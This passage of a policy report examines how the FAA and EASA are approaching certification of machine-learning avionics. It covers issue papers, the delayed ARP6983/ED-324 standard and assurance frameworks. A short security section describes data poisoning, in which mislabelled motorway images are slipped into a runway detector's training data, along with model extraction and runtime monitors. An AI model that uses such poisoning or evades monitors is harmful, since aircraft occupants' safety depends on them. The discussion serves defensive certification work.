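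The FAA can also change the terms on which it accepts a standard. It accepted ASTM's guide to electrical load analysis without changes in its May 2025 notice, but in November 2026 it accepted the same edition only with changes, which included replacing "should" with "must" throughout and adding data on lithium-ion batteries. It could also accept ARP6983 with changes, for example by accepting the objectives for data and writing its own for tests of the finished model.

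The FAA intends the Part 23 list for traditional aeroplanes and requires an evaluation, and possibly a modified means of compliance, for novel designs. Its May 2025 notice gives uncrewed and vertical take-off aeroplanes as examples. A neural network in the avionics of an otherwise ordinary aeroplane is a less obvious case, and the FAA would have to decide whether the list still applied.

### What applicants do meanwhile

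Until the FAA recognizes a general method, an applicant must agree on one with the FAA for its own project through an issue paper. The FAA's *Issue Paper Process* (2014) sets out four stages, in which the FAA describes the issue and its background, adds its position, adds the applicant's position, and writes a conclusion. When an applicant proposes a method outside existing policy, its position may come before the FAA's. Once the responsible FAA office approves the conclusion, the conclusion defines what the FAA requires on that issue.

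The FAA can use an issue paper to settle how a new technology will meet an existing regulation. If the regulations are inadequate because a design is novel or unusual, the FAA uses the paper to develop a special condition, an additional safety requirement for that project. According to the roadmap, existing regulations are adequate for learned AI, which suggests that many such projects will need only an agreed way to meet them.

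Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has taken a neural network through this process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function, which is DAL D, suggests the best altitude to a pilot, who can ignore the suggestion. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that a compact neural network replaces a computationally intensive algorithm. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function offered no new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". The company worked with the FAA for more than a year.

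Collins began with a white paper that gave the FAA three kinds of evidence:

- a description of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- an account of the training data and process, including how Collins collected and selected the data and which tools and settings it used;
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function.

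The two sides then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the network received no relief from the normal assurance requirements for being only one component of larger software.

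The case shows that the FAA can agree on a method for machine learning under its existing rules, though it is about as easy a case as a developer could choose. DAL D avoids the worst of the coverage and traceability problems. The original algorithm presumably also supplied correct answers for training and testing, so Collins had an independent specification to check the network against, whereas a runway detector has no such algorithm. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report the network's error rate or the size of its test set, so others cannot easily judge how much evidence the FAA considered enough.

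Other companies cannot simply adopt the agreement. The FAA refers to issue papers in later projects to keep its approach consistent, but its shortcut for reusing an approved paper on a new project applies only to the same applicant. A competitor with a similar function would need its own paper. The planned position papers would reduce this repetition for common uses, and recognition of ARP6983 could reduce it for a much wider range of products.

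### An alternative framework

The FAA is also exploring a way to assess systems that does not depend on a prescribed development process. It has worked with NASA and industry to develop the Overarching Properties, three conclusions that a developer should be able to justify about any system. Intent means the developer has defined the right behaviour. Correctness means the system behaves as defined. Innocuity means anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm. The developer supports each conclusion with an assurance case, a structured argument based on evidence, and the FAA would expect more rigour where failure would do more harm.

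For the runway detector, the developer might demonstrate intent by showing that the operational design domain and error limits reflect what a safe approach requires. Test results would support correctness. Innocuity would be much harder to establish, because the developer would have to argue that the detector causes no danger when it encounters something absent from the tests, such as a lit motorway that resembles a runway. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI and plans research into the kinds of aberrant behaviour designers should expect.

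One possible answer is runtime assurance, in which a separate system monitors the model in flight and limits its output or takes over if needed. The FAA asks why the designer does not use this backup as the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. A designer could reasonably reply that the backup is safe but less capable, for example because it can only abandon a landing approach. That reply works only if the monitor reliably detects when to intervene.

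In his 2023 presentation, Pham made the three properties the focus of the FAA's planned approach to certifying machine learning. In the roadmap, the FAA described them more cautiously as a promising alternative where traditional methods are hard to apply, with case studies still under way. The properties would give developers more freedom than ARP6983 in choosing evidence. They would also leave more to the judgement of individual FAA reviewers, since two developers could present quite different arguments for similar systems.

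## Ballots, objections and delay (2025–2026)

In February 2024, SAE Update reported that the committee was fine-tuning its draft for ballot. The first SAE ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In their August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE listed the remaining steps as a 45-day EUROCAE consultation, a second SAE ballot in March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

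EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August until mid-September. The committee was still working through the ballot comments and warned that both reviews might lead to changes in Draft 7. To clear the ballot comments alone by March 2026, it had to settle nearly 40 a week.

Neither SAE nor EUROCAE appears to have published a result for the second ballot or confirmed that it took place. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions extensive comments from the consultation and "strong alignment on the technical content", but no second ballot. It gives the third quarter of 2026 as the publication target. The same passage says an EASA consultation that closed in March 2026 is still open, so the committee had probably dropped its June target by March. In late October, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, showed a draft with a target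 of 31 December.

| Date of forecast | Who gave it | First issue expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mark Roboff, then chair of G-34 | Autumn 2022 |
| February 2021 | Gabreau and colleagues | 2022 |
| August 2025 | SAE International and EUROCAE | June 2026 |
| Probably early 2026 | EUROCAE, in its annual report | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Late October 2026 | EUROCAE, on the working group's page | 31 December 2026 |

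The early forecasts were wrong by about four years, while the target has slipped by only six months since August 2025. The December 2026 date still looks optimistic. The 2025 plan allowed three months between the second ballot and publication, so on the same timing the committee would have needed to ballot the text by the end of September 2026. It may have done so without announcing it, or shortened the last steps. Otherwise publication will probably move into 2027.

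### Process or product

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's main concern is that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. Their account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the FAA's roadmap, which proposed a separate standard for validating some models as black boxes.

The concern is well founded, because training breaks the chain of evidence that process checks rely on in conventional software. A team could choose its images well, label them accurately and keep complete records, and still produce a network that mistakes a wet taxiway for a runway. The committee's drafting method also favours process checks, because it starts from the faults that could enter at each step of development.

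But tests of the finished model also depend on process evidence. Pai's 26,393 images support an error rate only if they are independent and represent real operations. A reviewer cannot determine that from the test score and has to know where the images came from and how the developer selected them.

In technical meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its operational requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on these characteristics, then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The table applies the six characteristics to the helicopter weight estimator, using invented figures.

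| Characteristic | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | For a recorded takeoff at 5,000 kg, the model gives 5,080 kg |
| Behaviour | The outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The model still gives a weight for an airfield higher than the domain allows |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | On new takeoffs, the estimate is wrong by 90 kg on average |
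| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | There is 99% confidence that the true weight is within 250 kg of the estimate |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | A 1% change in measured engine power moves the estimate by 40 kg |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid input values | The domain includes takeoffs below −10 °C, but the data contain none |

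Data completeness is a property of the dataset, so even the FAA's list is not limited to the deployed model. The definition of behaviour is also odd because it counts every output inside the domain as intended, even a wildly wrong weight for an ordinary takeoff. The applicant would have to catch such an error through the other measures, and a measure of average error could easily hide it.

The committee answered the FAA in its August 2025 slides, presented at a meeting Trung Pham had invited it to. It described the draft as taking "a performance-based approach", arguing that safety in machine learning means performing at set thresholds with an accepted level of error. System-level requirements guide the model's performance, data quality and development process. Once deployed, the model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

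That answer is partly convincing, because the projects that followed interim drafts produced much of the evidence the FAA wants. For the weight estimator, the limit on mean error was a requirement for expected error, the sample-size calculation addressed confidence, and the range check dealt with some inputs from outside the domain. The deployed model matched the trained one exactly, so the test results applied to both. Sensitivity is less clearly covered. A developer could write a requirement for it, but Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention it in their summary of the draft.

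The two approaches differ most when one kind of evidence is missing. Suppose a developer wants to use a supplier's network that has excellent test results, but the supplier has lost the records of how it prepared the training images. The developer could not meet the draft's data management objectives. Under the FAA's approach, the developer might still succeed by testing the network on a new, well-documented dataset, although data completeness would be hard to show. A developer with perfect records but modest testing might satisfy the draft and still face more questions from the FAA.

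The FAA could probably settle this disagreement with an advisory circular. It could recognize the standard and add requirements for the six characteristics, much as it added guidance on modifiable software when it recognized DO-178C. The committee could also write the characteristics into the standard, but that would mean more changes to a text that is already late.

In its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the Aerospace Industries Association, the trade body for American aerospace manufacturers, asks regulators to judge AI by its role in the overall system "rather than by regulating the model itself". It also opposes stricter safety requirements for AI than for conventional systems with the same risk. This is reasonable in principle, but a regulator still needs some evidence about the model to know what risk it brings to the system.

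The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes nearly the opposite view. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers black-box systems unsuitable for uses such as onboard equipment and air traffic control if people cannot understand their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, that position would rule out most neural networks, including many that the draft is meant to cover.

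### EASA's conditions and its own rules

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". EASA wanted general guidance in place before it approved its first machine learning systems, so the committee's delays affect its plans more directly than the FAA's. EASA worried most that the standard would arrive too late for RMT.0742, the rulemaking task it is using to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation.

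EASA also set three conditions for recognizing the standard:

- It must continue to apply both to aircraft products and to air traffic management and air navigation services.
- It must continue to cover machine learning constituents and models from end to end.
- It must reflect a wide range of expected industry practice, drawing on several use cases and on experience from research and certification projects.

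Draft 7 appears to meet EASA's first two conditions, since it covers airborne and ground systems and the process from the model's requirements to the target hardware. The third is harder to judge. The committee planned to publish a separate report of use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now gives mid-2027 for what appears to be the same document. The delay does not violate EASA's condition, which concerns the content of the standard itself, but EASA may have to decide without the committee's fullest account of how the objectives work in practice.

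EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal under RMT.0742, in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2). Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposed standards cover assurance, ethics and human factors, and apply to AI that helps people or shares tasks with them. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit the criticality of AI systems and prevent safety-related ones from learning in operation. The draft standard has similar limits.

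EASA's first proposal is general, and a second is meant to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA would issue the second in 2026, but on 10 September 2026 Ryan described it as still to come. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

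The rules are therefore also late, so a standard published around the end of 2026 could still be in time for them. EUROCAE says EASA has already referred to the draft in NPA 2025-07. This is a good sign that EASA will recognise the standard, but it is not recognition, because the committee has been changing the text in response to comments.

EASA can also manage without the standard for a while. Its terms of reference for RMT.0742, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the agency's own concept paper, which sets out objectives for machine learning and ways of meeting them. EASA already applies the concept paper to individual projects through special conditions and certification review items, which serve a similar purpose to the FAA's issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

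EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August on a proposed third issue of its concept paper. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. The first issue of the committee's standard covers only supervised learning, so applicants will need another method for the added techniques even if EASA recognizes the standard in full. They will also need one for human factors, which the standard's first issue excludes but NPA 2025-07 covers.

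### What a split would cost

If the FAA and EASA recognize different methods, an applicant who wants to sell in both markets will have to follow both. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the duplicated work would raise costs dramatically and would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. They give no figures, and all three work for manufacturers that would bear the cost, but it is easy to see why doing the work twice would cost more.

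If a company certifies the weight estimator with the FAA first, using the six characteristics, its test results would probably be useful in Europe. But in its concept paper, EASA also asks for records that trace each version of the model back through training to the raw data, and for explanations that suit both engineers and users. A company that did not keep those records during development might have to collect new data and train the model again. A later update could then need two more rounds of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore advise companies to build machine learning components that can meet whichever regulator's requirement is stricter. This protects access to both markets, but the company pays for the stricter process even if it sells in only one.

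Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, attributes the difficulty the FAA and EASA have in harmonizing their regulations to their very different rulemaking processes. They can avoid most of the duplication without identical rules, because the existing US–EU aviation safety agreement lets each accept the other's certification findings. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest using the agreement for AI, along with joint pilot projects and issue papers that both regulators accept. The Aerospace Industries Association also wants mutual recognition, and warns that a regulator that moves too quickly could create rules that others cannot harmonize with. This warning favours the FAA's slower approach, though waiting also has a disadvantage if every company must negotiate its own method in the meantime.

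At their annual safety conference in June 2026, the FAA and EASA promised to cooperate more closely. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reported that they would harmonize approval pathways for advanced aviation technologies and speed up the integration of automated flight deck technologies. They also made commitments on simulators, portable devices in the cockpit, safety management systems, and sharing information on risks such as cyber threats and satellite navigation interference. Senior leaders will review progress regularly before the next conference in June 2027.

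Ryan's report does not mention machine learning or ARP6983. The pledge could still help, since some automated flight deck systems will presumably use machine learning. But it does not commit either regulator to accept the standard or the other regulator's evidence. An earlier joint statement, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, did name AI as a fast-emerging field in which regulators needed to work together.

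A 2026 bill in Congress, the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, would push the FAA to make more use of consensus standards. This would strengthen the case for recognizing ARP6983 once it is published, but it would not address the agency's specific objection to that standard.

### Security, human factors and later documents

The draft has also drawn criticism for leaving out security. In *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), the Aerospace Industries Association's cybersecurity subcommittee objected that standards bodies were protecting against unintentional errors but not deliberate attacks. It urged G-34 and WG-114 to include security in the first issue.

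One threat it describes is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to change what the model does. For the runway detector, an attacker might add a few hundred images of motorways labelled as runways. The draft requires accurate labels, but a check designed to find random mistakes could miss a small number of carefully chosen images. An attacker might also extract a deployed model to study it, or create conditions in which the system bypasses the model.

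Aviation already has security standards for aircraft, and EASA recognizes them as a means of compliance. The subcommittee thought they could help secure the software on board but not the data and computers used to train the model. It found no equivalent standard for ground software. It also argued that regulators could not approve a system without evidence that it was secure, so leaving security out could delay the products the standard was meant to enable. That argument is probably too strong, because an applicant can still propose its own protections for a particular project. But a developer who follows the whole standard will have to work out those protections without guidance from it.

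The committee did not add security to the first issue. Instead, WG-114 approved a subgroup on information security in July 2025, 17 months after the association's paper. In August the subgroup was still writing its charter and planned to start with a gap analysis. EUROCAE's existing group on aircraft security also supports WG-114's work.

Another subgroup deals with human factors, meaning how pilots, controllers and other users work with the system. Its charter had been approved by August 2025. The subgroup planned to choose use cases, identify the human-factors concerns each raised, and analyse how assurance could address them. Human factors matter even at the low assurance levels the draft allows, because a pilot who trusts an advisory system too much may stop checking it, and the safety assessment may have relied on that check.

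Both subgroups are producing reports, which appear with the other planned documents on EUROCAE's page for the working group:

| Document | Target date |
|---|---|
| Assessment of human factors concerns | 31 December 2026 |
| Assessment of information security concerns | 31 December 2026 |
| Supporting information for ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |
| Use cases for ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |
| Reinforcement learning considerations and gap analysis | 30 June 2027 |

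The titles of the first two suggest that they will identify problems rather than set requirements, as the committee's Statement of Concerns did in 2021. Turning that document into a standard has taken more than five years. Work on security and human factors may go faster because the committee now has a lifecycle to which it can add objectives, but requirements on either are unlikely soon.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, guided by a reward, instead of from labelled examples. A developer might train a controller on millions of simulated approaches and reward the smooth ones. The developer would have no fixed set of labelled data to check against the operational design domain, because the model's actions determine which situations it encounters. The developer would also have to show that the reward reflects what safe flight requires and that the simulator behaves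 enough like the aircraft.

In August 2025 the committee named reinforcement learning as an example of what a second issue of the standard would cover. The 2021 plan had scheduled that issue for 2024. EUROCAE's page now lists a date for the gap analysis but no second issue.
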